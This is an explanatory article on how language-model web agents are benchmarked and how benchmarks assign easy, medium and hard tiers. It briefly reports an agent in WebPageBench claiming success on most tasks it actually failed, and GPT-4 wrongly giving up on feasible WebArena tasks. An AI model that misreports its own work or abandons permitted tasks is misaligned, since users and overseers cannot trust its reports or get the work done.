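# Difficulty tiers for evaluating language-model web agents, and whether benchmark performance predicts real-world web use

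## What is a web agent, and how is it tested?

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser. A person gives it a task in ordinary words, such as finding a flight or filling in a form, and the model chooses the clicks and keystrokes to complete it. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, is one example. Researchers test web agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. Many benchmarks divide their tasks into easy, medium and hard, though the criteria differ.

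People mostly care about a benchmark score because it might predict whether an agent will complete their own tasks. How well it predicts this depends a good deal on how the agent works and how the testers obtained the score.

### The loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle, which Google, whose Gemini models can operate a browser, describes in its developer documentation. An application sends the model the user's task and a screenshot of the current screen. The model proposes an action, such as clicking a certain point, and gives a brief reason. The application's code performs the action in the browser and sends back a new screenshot, and the model proposes the next action.

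The model controls the browser only through the code around it. In Google's version, the model outputs a point on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and the code converts it to pixels. In a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, a click at (450, 120) lands on pixel (648, 108).

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, write the same cycle in symbols. Let *I* be the instruction, *o*ₜ the observation at step *t* (whatever the model receives of the page) and *a*ₜ the action. The model *M* receives the context

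*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *I*)

and produces *a*ₜ = *M*(*c*ₜ). The browser environment *E* then yields the next observation, *o*ₜ₊₁ = *E*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ). In practice He and colleagues trim the context. They keep the full history of the model's thoughts and actions but only the three most recent observations, because a long trail of old pages may confuse the model.

An agent's observation of a page can be a screenshot or text. The text comes from the page's code, which browsers hold as a tree of elements called the DOM (Document Object Model). A shorter variant, the accessibility tree, keeps only the elements that matter for displaying the page and lists each one's role, wording and properties. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) puts a number in front of every element, so that a model reading "[1582] Add to Cart" can reply "click [1582]". A system by He and colleagues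 draws the numbers onto the screenshot instead. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, working from the DOM is fast but uses many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while screenshots are slower and use fewer. Anthropic would extract the text to summarise a Wikipedia article and take screenshots to shop for a laptop case on Amazon.

In one task from *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), agents had to find the list of men's blazers, in black and size M, on the site of the clothing retailer Uniqlo. Starting from a given page of the site, the agent has to reach the men's blazers through the menus or the search box, then set one filter for colour and another for size. Operator meant to select black but selected blue. This was an error of grounding, the step from an intended action to a particular spot on the page. Because Operator worked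 in a loop, it could check the result, find the wrong colour and correct it, which an agent that had planned all its clicks in advance could not have done.

The model usually ends the run. WebVoyager gives it seven actions: click, type, scroll, wait, go back, jump to a search engine, and answer, which ends the run and gives the user the result. The surrounding software can also stop a run. WebVoyager allows 15 steps, counting actions that fail with an error. According to Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, errors, safety blocks and the user's own decision can also stop a run, and the user must confirm certain actions, such as a purchase.

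An agent's claim to have finished a task is weak evidence that it succeeded. In *WebPageBench* (2026), a benchmark that checks events on the page, the model gemini-3.8-flash running in the open-source Browser-Use software reported completing nearly every task, including most of the ones it failed.

### Model and harness

Much of what the last few paragraphs describe is outside the model. The harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software that shows the model the page, offers it a set of actions and determines when a run ends. Anthropic writes that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

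Even one line of a harness can change an agent's score. Zhou and colleagues included some impossible tasks in their benchmark, such as finding a phone number that the site does not list, and told the model to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing it raised GPT-4's overall score, but GPT-4 then recognised fewer of the impossible tasks.

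Swapping the whole harness can change which model scores higher. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran a dozen models on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark that contains the Uniqlo task, using two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. OpenAI's o3 scored ten points higher in SeeAct than in Browser-Use, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher in Browser-Use. As a result, o3 beat Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct but lost to it in Browser-Use. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found the same kind of reversal among agents that are not specific to the web, and in *WebPageBench* the ranking of the harnesses depended on which model they ran.

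The importance of the harness relative to the model is less clear. *ShellBench* (2026) compared 18 models in five harnesses on everyday tasks. The best and worst models in the same harness differed by a median of 47.9 points, while the best and worst harnesses for the same model differed by a median of only 8.3. The first gap is large partly because the 18 models include weak ones. Among the five highest-scoring models, the medians were 7.9 points across models and 9.6 across harnesses. Choosing the top five by score narrows the gap between models almost by construction, so this result doesn't establish a general rule. It does suggest that anyone choosing among leading systems should ask about the harness as well as the model.

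The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends reporting a browser agent's success together with the form of its observations, its available actions, its budget for searches and retries, and its memory policy.

### Success rate

The usual score is the success rate, the share of tasks judged fully completed:

success rate = tasks completed ÷ tasks attempted

Agents get no credit for partial work. An agent that finds the black blazers but overlooks the size gets the same score as one that never leaves the home page. He and colleagues, following WebArena, also disregard whether the agent took the best route.

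Models also behave differently from one run to the next, and a plain success rate describes a single attempt. Anthropic distinguishes it from two measures of repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance of three successes is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass^k is the relevant measure for someone who wants an agent to reorder the groceries every week.

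### Offline, sandboxed and live benchmarks

The first benchmarks in this line used pages that looked little like real websites. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents complete web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Its best-known part is MiniWoB, a collection of small synthetic pages, each with one brief exercise such as pressing a named button or picking a date. The researchers also had crowdworkers write questions about real websites and demonstrate the answers, and they stored the web traffic to replay later. They wanted varied tasks taken from the web, but also tests whose results would stay reproducible as the web changed. Designers of later benchmarks have also had to trade these two aims against each other.

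Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) emphasised variety in *Mind2Web*. They hired annotators to propose and demonstrate tasks on 137 popular websites, saved every page used in the demonstrations, and had 2,350 tasks after checking. By their count, the pages average 1,135 elements and the tasks 7.3 actions, compared with 28 elements and 3.6 actions in MiniWoB++, an extension of MiniWoB.

Mind2Web is an offline benchmark that compares an agent's choices on saved pages with a recorded human path. At each step the agent receives the saved page and the correct history so far, and it must choose the same element and operation as the human did. A task counts as a success only if every step matches. The test is fast, cheap to run and identical for every agent, but the agent never sees the results of its own actions. On an offline version of the Uniqlo task, the click on blue would count as an error, and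 the next saved page would show black already selected, so the agent could not correct its own mistake. An agent that set the size before the colour would probably fail too, even though it would end at the same list.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem of several valid paths, and *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) adds alternative correct actions to the data to reduce this problem. Offline tests are still in use. For example, *BrowserForge* (2026) reports results on a version of Mind2Web with saved pages as well as on live sites.

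A sandboxed benchmark lets the agent act and see the results on working websites that the testers run themselves. To build one such benchmark, WebArena, Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, picked out four common kinds of site, and set up one of each: a shop, a discussion forum, a platform for software projects and a system for managing an online store. They filled the sites with data from real counterparts and added tools such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia. The agent can click anywhere, its mistakes have consequences, and the testers can reset the sites. WebArena's 812 tasks therefore include write tasks, which submit or change something, such as a forum post or an order, as well as read tasks, which only find information.

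Zhou and colleagues avoided live sites because pages change without notice and many sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. Either problem would make it unfair to compare agents tested at different times.

Sandboxes include few websites, because convincing copies are hard to build, and they lose some of the open web's realism. *REAL*, a newer sandbox by Garg, Caples and colleagues, copies 11 well-known services, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail. It can simulate slow responses or errors on demand, which no outsider can do on the real Amazon. But it also makes tasks easier than they would be on the open web by fixing every price and date, logging the agent in beforehand and leaving out CAPTCHAs.

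Live benchmarks test the agent on real public websites as they are at that moment. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 such sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. To build it, He and colleagues started from rewritten Mind2Web tasks, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more, and checked the results by hand. The agent also faces adverts, pop-up windows and constant updates, which He and colleagues wanted in the test because a useful agent has to cope with them.

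Live tests lose repeatability because websites change. A flight price that was right on Monday may be wrong on Tuesday, and He and colleagues could give a full list of stable correct answers for only 22.3% of their tasks. Tasks also go out of date. Xue and colleagues revisited 650 Mind2Web tasks to build a live benchmark and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference path.

Live testing is also limited because write tasks on real sites have real effects, such as an order that ships and has to be paid for. He et al. left out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, which excludes much of what people do online under their own names. A benchmark that runs on the real web may therefore still cover only fairly low-risk tasks.

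### Who decides that a task is done

A programmed check is code that inspects the result, for instance by looking up the newest post on WebArena's forum and testing whether it contains the requested words. A human reviewer looks through the screenshots and actions of a run and decides whether the agent completed the task. A model judge is a language model that reads the same kind of record and judges whether the agent completed the task.

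Benchmarks often combine these methods. Garg and colleagues use code to check tasks that change something and a model to judge tasks that ask for information. He and colleagues rely on human reviewers and test GPT-4V as a cheaper substitute. All three methods produce errors, which can be large enough to change what a published score means.

### Two ways for a score to predict real use

A benchmark can be used to predict how often agents will succeed in real use, or to predict which agents will succeed more often than others. Suppose agents A, B and C complete 80%, 70% and 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and later complete 50%, 40% and 30% of the tasks that their users set them. The level gap, meaning the difference between the benchmark success rate and the success rate in the setting of interest, is 30 points for each agent, so the benchmark predicted their success rates poorly. Rank agreement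 was perfect, however, because the benchmark put the agents in the right order.

If the users' success rates had instead been 60%, 70% and 80%, the benchmark would have matched the average over the three agents exactly but reversed their order. It therefore helps to report agreement on the average and agreement on the order separately, as Xue and colleagues do on a smaller question, when they compare a model judge's scores with those of human reviewers.

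Whether a benchmark needs to predict an agent's real-world success rate or only how agents rank depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between products can rely on the ranking if it holds in real use, even when success rates there differ greatly from benchmark scores. A person deciding whether to let an agent place orders unattended needs to know its real-world success rate, and knowing that other agents are worse helps little. In both cases, the benchmark ranks pairs of model and harness, so a ranking from one laboratory's harness may not hold for the harness in the product people use.

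## How do benchmarks decide which tasks are easy, medium or hard?

A single success rate averages over tasks that may need two clicks or forty, so a separate score for each difficulty tier is more informative. WebArena and WebVoyager have no tiers, as Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *WebForge*. Benchmarks that do have tiers assign them by counting different things, such as browser actions, requirements in the task, or gaps in the instructions.

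Most benchmarks set a task's tier in advance, based on features of the task. Testers can also set the tier from results, by calling a task hard if few agents solve it. The two methods can put the same task in different tiers, so *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses "difficulty" for the label its rule gives a task and "hardness" for how hard the task really is.

### Counting a person's steps

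Online-Mind2Web uses the simplest rule. Xue and colleagues sorted its tasks by the number of steps a human annotator needed to complete each one, which they call the task's reference length. Tasks of up to 5 steps are easy, tasks of 6 to 10 are medium, and tasks of 11 or more are hard. The benchmark has 83 easy, 143 medium and 74 hard tasks.

The rule measures each task on the website where the agent will attempt it. This is useful because, as Xue and colleagues point out, tasks with the same goal can differ a lot in complexity from one site to another. For example, filtering products by colour takes fewer steps when a shop's site shows the filter beside the product list than when the filter is behind two menus, so the reference length is shorter.

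But the rule treats all steps as equally difficult. Copying twelve given values into a form is trivial, yet it counts as a hard task because it takes at least twelve steps. Choosing the right product among forty near-identical ones may be harder but take only one click. The count is also based on the steps a person took, and an agent may take a different path. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference. One extra pop-up to close can also move a task into the next tier by turning five steps into six.

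*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure of visual difficulty to the step count. Its 910 tasks use three self-hosted sites (classified adverts, a shop and a forum), and all require the agent to understand images. Each task has an action label and a visual label. The action label is based on an estimate of how many actions a person would need, with up to three rated easy, four to nine medium, and ten or more hard. For the visual label, recognising colours, shapes or the presence of a cat is easy. Telling patterns apart or reading short, large text is medium. Comparing several images, reading small or lengthy text, or noticing fine details is hard. The overall tier is the average of the two labels, although annotators could depart from it when a task mainly tested one skill.

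The visual difficulty label seems to measure something that step counts don't. GPT-4V with numbered screenshots, the best agent in the main experiments, succeeded on 21.4% of visually easy tasks, 14.3% of medium ones and 12.4% of hard ones, although its runs were about equally long at each level (9.5, 9.4 and 10.2 steps on average). A rule based on steps alone would have put many of these tasks in the same tier.

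The visual label is still a rough guide. Among tasks with few actions, GPT-4V did better on the visually hard ones (26.3%) than on the visually medium ones (20.5%). None of the agents Koh and colleagues tested completed one task labelled easy on both measures, which asked them to put the red product in the second row into the shopping cart. Some clicked a blue tablecloth in the first row and gave up when they could not order it in red.

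Averaging the labels also loses information. A task that takes two clicks but requires a very fine visual distinction gets the same overall tier as a task that is moderately demanding in both respects, even though an agent with weak visual perception would fail the first far more often.

### Counting requirements

WebGym is a collection of nearly 300,000 tasks for training web agents, too many for people to try out one by one. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write a rubric for each task, listing the facts that a successful run must establish. The number of facts determines the task's difficulty: 1 to 3 is easy, 4 to 6 is medium, and 7 or more is hard. Bai and colleagues deliberately made about 80% of the training tasks easy so that agents would learn basic skills.

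One of their hard tasks is to find an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition. The rubric has nine facts in three groups. Two concern the concert's time and location, three concern the pianist (name, prize and a video link), and four concern the event (date, city, venue and web page). The designers also made five simpler versions of this task by keeping some groups and dropping others, leaving between three and seven facts in each.

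Tasks with more facts tend to take more steps. In runs that ended with an answer, agents took an average of 7.8 steps on easy tasks, 9.9 on medium and 11.9 on hard. But the tiers overlap a good deal, and the most common run lengths were only 3.7, 4.9 and 5.5 steps. Bai and colleagues left out medium and hard runs of more than 30 steps, which may have narrowed the gaps between tiers.

A weakness of the rule is that the count depends on how a language model happens to divide up a sentence. Two examples in the supplement to *WebGym* show how far this can go:

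- A task asks how much a pet-food maker recommends feeding an adult British Shorthair cat each day. The rubric has five facts, so the task is medium. Four of them only restate what the user said about the cat: its breed, age, weight and activity level.
- Another task asks which food groups a diet programme eliminates, and why it eliminates each one. The rubric has two facts, so the task is easy, although the second fact covers a separate reason for every food group.

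The count also doesn't account for how the website is organised. A request with four requirements is medium whether the site is well organised or puts every requirement on a different page.

### Leaving things out of the instructions

A task can become harder when its instructions explain less, even if the work stays the same. WorkArena++ has tiers that isolate this effect. The benchmark extends *WorkArena* (2024), which is built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal requests. The original 33 tasks, which come in 19,912 variants, are level 1 of WorkArena++. Most consist of one basic operation, such as filtering a list or filling in a form with given values.

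*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) chains such operations into 341 workflows and presents each one at both level 2 and level 3, making 682 tasks. At level 2, a chat message lists the steps. At level 3, the agent gets a ticket, as an employee would, with the details of the case but not the steps, which it may have to look up in the company's knowledge base.

In one workflow, the agent cleans up a list of expenses. The level 2 message has instructions to open the "Expense Lines" module, filter the list for a certain code, and delete all but one of the duplicate entries. The level 3 message has only an instruction to complete the task. A ticket on the screen refers to an article with the company's rules for managing expenses, so the agent has to read the ticket, find the article, remember the rules and then do the same filtering and deleting.

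Because the workflows are identical, any fall in scores from level 2 to level 3 must come from the instructions and the extra reading. GPT-4o completed 3.0% of the level 2 tasks and none at level 3, but its level 2 score was too low to measure the size of the effect well from the drop. Boisvert and colleagues also gave a smaller sample of tasks to 15 people, most of them new to ServiceNow, who completed 93.9% at both levels. So tiers that differ in difficulty for agents may not differ for people, at least when difficulty is measured by success rather than time or effort.

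Level 2 tasks are mainly longer than level 1 tasks, while level 3 tasks remove the explanation that level 2 tasks include, so the three levels do not form a single scale. The benchmark has no short tasks with vague instructions, though such tasks are probably common in ordinary use.

### Steps, tools and judgement

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for general AI assistants. Many require browsing, but others involve spreadsheets, images or audio files, and every question has one short correct answer. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, sorted the questions by the number of steps and tools that the annotators had used to answer them:

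- Level 1 questions generally need no tools, or one tool and no more than 5 steps.
- Level 2 questions generally need roughly 5 to 10 steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 questions may need any number of steps and tools.

In a level 1 question, the assistant has to find the number of participants in a particular clinical trial, as listed on a US government website. A level 3 question starts from a photograph of two astronauts on a NASA page. The assistant has to identify the one who appears smaller, find his astronaut group, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was.

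Mialon and colleagues call these definitions loose. A question with fewer than ten steps can still go into level 3 if it requires complicated navigation. Annotators can therefore use their judgement to correct for some of what a count misses, but nobody can reconstruct the levels from the counts. Annotators also decided what counted as a step, so one step may cover several browser actions.

Later papers describe GAIA's levels differently. *ReThinker* (2026) gives fewer than 5 steps for level 1, 5 to 10 for level 2 and more than 10 for level 3. It uses 103 text-only GAIA questions, with 39 at level 1, 52 at level 2 and 12 at level 3. *SCOPE* (2025) gives 1 to 2 steps for level 1 and 3 to 5 for level 2. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* doesn't mention steps, and describes level 1 as solvable by very good language models and level 3 as a sign of a strong jump in capability. These differences don't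 affect scores, because the questions keep their original labels. But someone who relied on *SCOPE* would think level 2 questions take about half as many steps as they do.

### Designing difficulty into the task

Designers of the benchmarks above mostly collected or wrote tasks and then graded them. WebForge sets the level first and uses language models to build a task to match. One model drafts a plan for a given subject area and level, and another revises it. An agent then builds a small working website, a second agent repairs faults and adds nuisances such as cookie banners, and a third replays the known solution in a browser to check that the task can be completed within 50 steps. Of 1,260 candidate tasks, 934 passed, with 301 at level 1, 340 at level 2 and 293 at level 3.

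The plan grades the task from 1 to 3 on seven factors. The table describes grades 2 and 3, and anything less demanding is grade 1.

| Factor | What it measures | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump depth | Page changes from start to finish | 3–5 | 6 or more |
| Jump breadth | Most options to consider on one page | 3–5 | 6 or more |
| Page interaction | Actions on a page, such as form fields and buttons | 3–5 | 6 or more |
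| Visual complexity | Reliance on images | Reading one simple chart or picture | For example, comparing two charts |
| Information complexity | Effort to find the key facts | Scanning a moderately dense page | Long documents, with facts buried in noise |
| Reasoning and calculation | Thinking beyond looking things up | Simple arithmetic or comparison | Several steps of reasoning, or optimisation |
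| Risk | Actions that the agent can't undo | Clear confirmation request | No obvious warning |

The seven grades then determine the overall level:

- Level 1 allows at most two factors at grade 2 and none at grade 3.
- Level 2 requires at least two factors at grade 2 and allows at most one at grade 3.
- Level 3 requires at least two factors at grade 3 and at least two at grade 2.

In one level 3 task, the agent books a wedding venue in May. It must find the cheaper dates on a colour-coded price calendar, compare them with a chart of when the white roses bloom, and pick a Saturday if possible, which leaves only 16 May. It then fills in the booking form and reports the confirmation code and total price. In the plan, jump depth, visual complexity and reasoning are grade 3, and the other four factors are grade 2.

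These rules work for building new tasks but would classify existing ones poorly. A task with exactly two factors at grade 2 and the rest at grade 1 satisfies both level 1 and level 2. A task with all seven factors at grade 3 has no level, because level 3 also requires two factors at grade 2. A task that is trivial except for a delete button with no warning also has no level, because one extreme demand is not enough for level 3, though a user might care about that task more than any other.

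The seven factors also overlap. Yuan and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each pair of factors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both put the tasks in the same order. The average was 0.495, and the correlation between jump depth and reasoning reached 0.754. Some of this overlap comes from the rules for level 3, which raise several factors together. An agent's low score on deep tasks can't be attributed to depth alone, because most of those tasks also require more reasoning. A separate problem is that only 13 of the 934 tasks are at grade 3 for risk.

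### Checking the tiers against results

A tier set in advance is a prediction that agents will find some tasks harder than others. Yuan and colleagues tested their levels on 12 models and text-only versions of two of them. The average success rate fell from 73.9% at level 1 to 54.8% at level 2 and 28.1% at level 3, so the levels were in the right order.

The difference in difficulty between levels depends on the agent, however. Gemini 3 Pro, the best performer, scored 86.4%, 82.1% and 58.0% on levels 1, 2 and 3, so medium tasks were only slightly harder for it than easy ones. GPT-5 Nano scored 61.8%, 25.9% and 6.1%, with most of the drop between easy and medium.

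Yuan and colleagues also counted the tasks that at least one of the 14 variants solved:

| WebForge level | Tasks | Solved by at least one variant | Average number of variants that solved a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | 286 (95.0%) | 10.4 |
| 2 | 340 | 317 (93.2%) | 7.9 |
| 3 | 293 | 224 (76.5%) | 4.3 |

By this measure, levels 1 and 2 hardly differ. Almost every task at both levels was solved by at least one model, though fewer models solved the level 2 tasks. At level 3, nearly a quarter of the tasks were solved by none of the 14 models. These percentages are specific to this group of models, and adding more models can only raise the share of tasks solved by at least one.

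The 15 level 1 tasks that no variant solved fit the rule least well. They may be hard in a way that the seven factors leave out, as the task involving the red product in the second row was for agents on VisualWebArena. They may also be faulty. The checking agent completed each of them, but it had the solution, so it could have missed that an instruction was too unclear to follow without it.

### Deriving the tiers from results

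If the aim is to predict which tasks agents will fail, it may seem simpler to drop the advance rules and sort tasks by how many agents solve them. Examiners often grade questions this way, by the share of candidates who answer correctly. For a web task, the measure would be

share solved = agents that solved the task ÷ agents that attempted it

and the testers would choose cut-offs, for instance calling a task hard if fewer than a third of the agents solved it. On WebForge, the 15 unsolved level 1 tasks would then be hard, and any level 3 task that most of the variants completed would leave the hard tier.

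The advantage of this method is that nobody has to know in advance what makes a task hard. A confusing menu, an odd date format or a misleading picture affects the label in proportion to the trouble it causes the agents. The main drawback is that the label depends on the agents as much as on the task. If the testers replaced the 14 variants with stronger ones, the same tasks would move to easier tiers. Faulty tasks would also collect in the hard tier, because a wrong answer key produces failures just as a difficult task does.

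Sorting tasks by how often agents fail them is also circular if the same agents are then scored on those tiers. Their scores are bound to fall from easy to hard, so the fall is not evidence about their abilities. Chance adds to the problem because a few tasks will be in the hard tier only because several agents were unlucky, and these will look easier on a second run. Testers can avoid much of this by using one group of agents to set the tiers and another to measure the scores.

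Tiers set in advance stay fixed, which makes them better for tracking progress over several years. They can also help explain a failure, since the label describes a feature of the task. But their designers usually justify them by results. Mialon and colleagues treat models' lower scores at higher levels as support for GAIA's definitions, and Koh and colleagues make a similar check. This is reasonable, but it shows only that the labels are right on average, and many individual tasks could still be in the wrong tier.

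### One task under several rules

Suppose a user opens a furniture shop's sofa page and gives an agent this task: "Find the two-seater under £600 that is in stock, has washable covers, comes with free delivery and matches the striped armchair at the top of the page, and put it in the basket." The page shows these details for all twenty sofas. A person would scroll down, open the right sofa and click "Add to basket".

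| Benchmark whose rule applies | What the rule counts | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 3 steps | Easy |
| GAIA | 3 steps, one tool | Level 1 |
| VisualWebArena | 3 actions (easy), a fine visual match (hard) | Medium |
| WebForge | 1 factor at grade 3, 3 factors at grade 2 | Level 2 |
| WebGym | 7 facts | Hard |

The seven facts are the size, price, stock, covers, delivery, matching stripes and basket. If GPT-4o merged two of them, the task would drop to medium. The WebForge level can also change with one small judgement. With twenty sofas, jump breadth is at grade 3, and visual complexity, information complexity and reasoning are plausibly at grade 2. If a designer thought that matching the stripes deserved a 3, two factors would be at grade 3 and two at grade 2, which would make it a level 3 task.

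WorkArena++ would rate the same purchase differently depending on how the request arrived. If a message spelled out the clicks, the task would be at the lower end of difficulty. If a ticket said "Order the sofa for reception" and the requirements were in an article on office furniture, the task would resemble level 3, even though the agent would add the same sofa to the basket.

The task is short, has many conditions and requires a careful look at two pictures. Each rule measures some of these features, so none of the labels is wrong. The label that best predicts failure would depend on the agent. An agent that reads pages as text might never see the stripes, while one with good vision might forget the free delivery requirement.

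### Why "hard" on two benchmarks is not the same thing

Benchmarks that use the same kind of rule can still set different cutoffs. A four-step task is easy on Online-Mind2Web but has a medium action label on VisualWebArena, and a ten-step task is medium on the first but hard on the second. The share of hard tasks also varies, from 12% of the text-only GAIA questions in *ReThinker* to 25% of Online-Mind2Web and 31% of WebForge. If an agent's score in each tier stays the same across benchmarks, its overall success rate will be lower on a benchmark with a larger share of hard tasks.

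Tier names can mislead readers who compare benchmarks, because one benchmark's middle tier can be much harder for a model than another benchmark as a whole. Koh and colleagues gave GPT-4o numbered screenshots, and it completed 19.8% of all VisualWebArena tasks, including the hard ones. Boisvert and colleagues also gave it numbered screenshots, and it completed 3.8% of the tasks in level 2, the middle tier of WorkArena++. Other differences between the two harnesses may explain part of this fivefold gap, but probably not all of it.

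"The agent solves 60% of hard web tasks" means little without the name of the benchmark and its rule for labeling tasks hard. Two agents' scores on the hard tier are comparable if both attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. To compare the hard tiers of two benchmarks, testers would have to run the same agents on both, in the same harness. The results would show which tier was harder for those agents, but the order might reverse with later agents.

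## What do easy, medium and hard web tasks require an agent to do?

Two tasks with the same tier label can involve very different work. Most benchmark tasks involve some mix of three types of work: operating one control on a page, such as dragging a slider to the right value; filling in a form spread over several pages, such as an insurance form forty screens long; and exploring without knowing the path or when to stop, such as searching several shops for the cheapest graphics card. These types correspond only loosely to easy, medium and hard.

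*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) divides the work more finely, into three categories of action. Operational actions are clicking, typing and selecting an option. Navigational actions are opening an address, using a menu and going back or forward. Informational actions include searching, filtering, finding a fact on a page, filling in a form and reviewing entries for errors. Li and Waldo built small tests of these actions and ran two early agents on them, the text-based natbot and SeeAct, which also uses screenshots. Natbot succeeded in 85% of operational trials and all menu trials, but only 44% of informational trials. SeeAct succeeded in 76%, 96% and 41%, respectively.

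Both agents are old, but the pattern is a useful starting point. Natbot could click and type, but when asked to show only the orders from the USA, it looked for "USA" among the names instead of the countries. The categories also depend on one another. SeeAct failed on every complex form, partly because it could not operate one common kind of selection list.

### Operating a single control

A control is a part of the page that responds to the user, such as a button, a date picker or a slider. The agent has to find the right control and operate it correctly, and it can fail at either step.

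One task in *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a page with three similar small tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the Invoices table to show late payments in euros. To do this, it sets the payment status to "Late" and the currency to "EUR", then clicks that table's own "Apply" button. Filtering the Orders table instead would be an error of location. Setting both filters without clicking "Apply" would be an error of operation, because the filters take effect only after the click.

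To cover such controls systematically, Guan and colleagues listed 97 types from accessibility guidance and popular libraries of ready-made page parts. They made 30 tasks for each type, or 2,910 in total. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the specifications, and the programming agent Claude Code built the pages. A person then performed every task twice, which exposed broken tasks and provided a human reference. The person needed a median of two actions and an average of 4.8 seconds per task, so most of these tasks would be easy by Online-Mind2Web's step count.

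Guan and colleagues tested six general-purpose models with four ways of seeing and operating the page, and allowed 20 steps per task. The best combination, Gemini 3 Flash in the Browser-Use harness, completed 95.2% of the tasks. Results depended heavily on the model's input. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% with a screenshot and the accessibility tree, but 48.9% when it had only the screenshot and had to give coordinates for each click.

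They also depended on the control. Averaged over the six models and four modes, agents completed 91.6% of the tasks with buttons, links, tabs and similar controls, but only 47.7% of those in the drag-and-drop family. Some of the hardest controls took a person one or two actions:

| Control | Average actions by a person | Average success of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Table columns with adjustable widths | 1.7 | 24.4% |
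| Divider between two panes | 1.3 | 38.3% |
| Slider with two handles | 1.9 | 39.9% |
| Rich text editor | 4.9 | 40.7% |
| Picker for a range of dates and times | 10.5 | 48.9% |
| Browser's standard drop-down list | 1.4 | 53.1% |

Nine of the 97 types took the person two actions or fewer, while agents succeeded on them less than 60% of the time. Guan and colleagues describe all nine as spatial manipulation, and most do involve dragging something to an exact place. But the standard drop-down list doesn't fit that description, so dragging can't fully explain the agents' failures. Guan and colleagues found no type that was hard for people and easy for agents.

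A run by GPT-5.4 mini shows why dragging is difficult. Working from screenshots, the agent had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. It picked the right meter immediately, but the bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so a one-pixel error changed the value by about one point. The agent made smaller and smaller adjustments and ran out of steps at about 28%. A person can watch the value change during the drag and let go at the right moment, but this agent received a new screenshot only after each action, which probably explains much of the difference.

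Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failed runs by cause. In 20.2%, the agent had the right control but could not set it to the right value. In 19.9%, it lost a temporary state, for example because a menu closed before it made its choice. Another 11.6% lacked a confirming click, and 11.2% involved the wrong element. These shares are rough, partly because the sorting program started with a default cause for each type of control and changed it only if it found signs of another in the run's record. For instance, it initially labeled slider failures as errors in setting a value. When GPT-5.4 read one model's failed runs instead, it attributed 31.6% of them to the wrong element.

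Each task's specification also includes ratings from 1 to 5 on seven scales meant to capture what makes a control difficult, set before any agent attempted the task. The table shows the linear correlation between each rating and the agents' failure rate.

| Rating | What raises it | Overall | Screenshot only | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision requirement | A value or position that must be exact | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
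| Target acquisition | Small or closely spaced targets | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Density and choice interference | Many other options nearby | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Feedback dynamics | Responses that are brief or hard to notice | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Depth and layering | Menus or pop-ups inside others | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Semantic observability | A state that the page does not show clearly | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
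| Disambiguation load | Several similar controls | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Precision predicts failure best, but its correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between tasks. The number of similar controls, the main difficulty in the invoices task, barely predicts failure on average. Every rating predicts failure better for agents that see only a screenshot than for those in Browser-Use, which can also work from the page's code. For example, a nested menu is a real obstacle for screenshot-only agents but hardly hinders agents that can use the code.

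The specifications also put each task in one of four overall difficulty tiers, and average success fell from 87.3% in the lowest tier to 65.2% in the highest. So even tasks built around one control differ a lot in difficulty, and the tiers predict that difficulty fairly well on average.

These figures may understate what the models can do, because Guan and colleagues did not use OpenAI's own tools for operating a computer and their screenshots showed no cursor. They also made a separate set of 912 hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, completed 65.4% of them from screenshots.

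Guan and colleagues leave for future work the question of how well skill with single controls carries over to longer tasks. Older results from Li and Waldo suggest that it may not always carry over. SeeAct clicked links well in isolated tests, but in a shopping task it missed the product link on all 13 attempts because it tried to click the larger box around the link.

### Filling in a form across several pages

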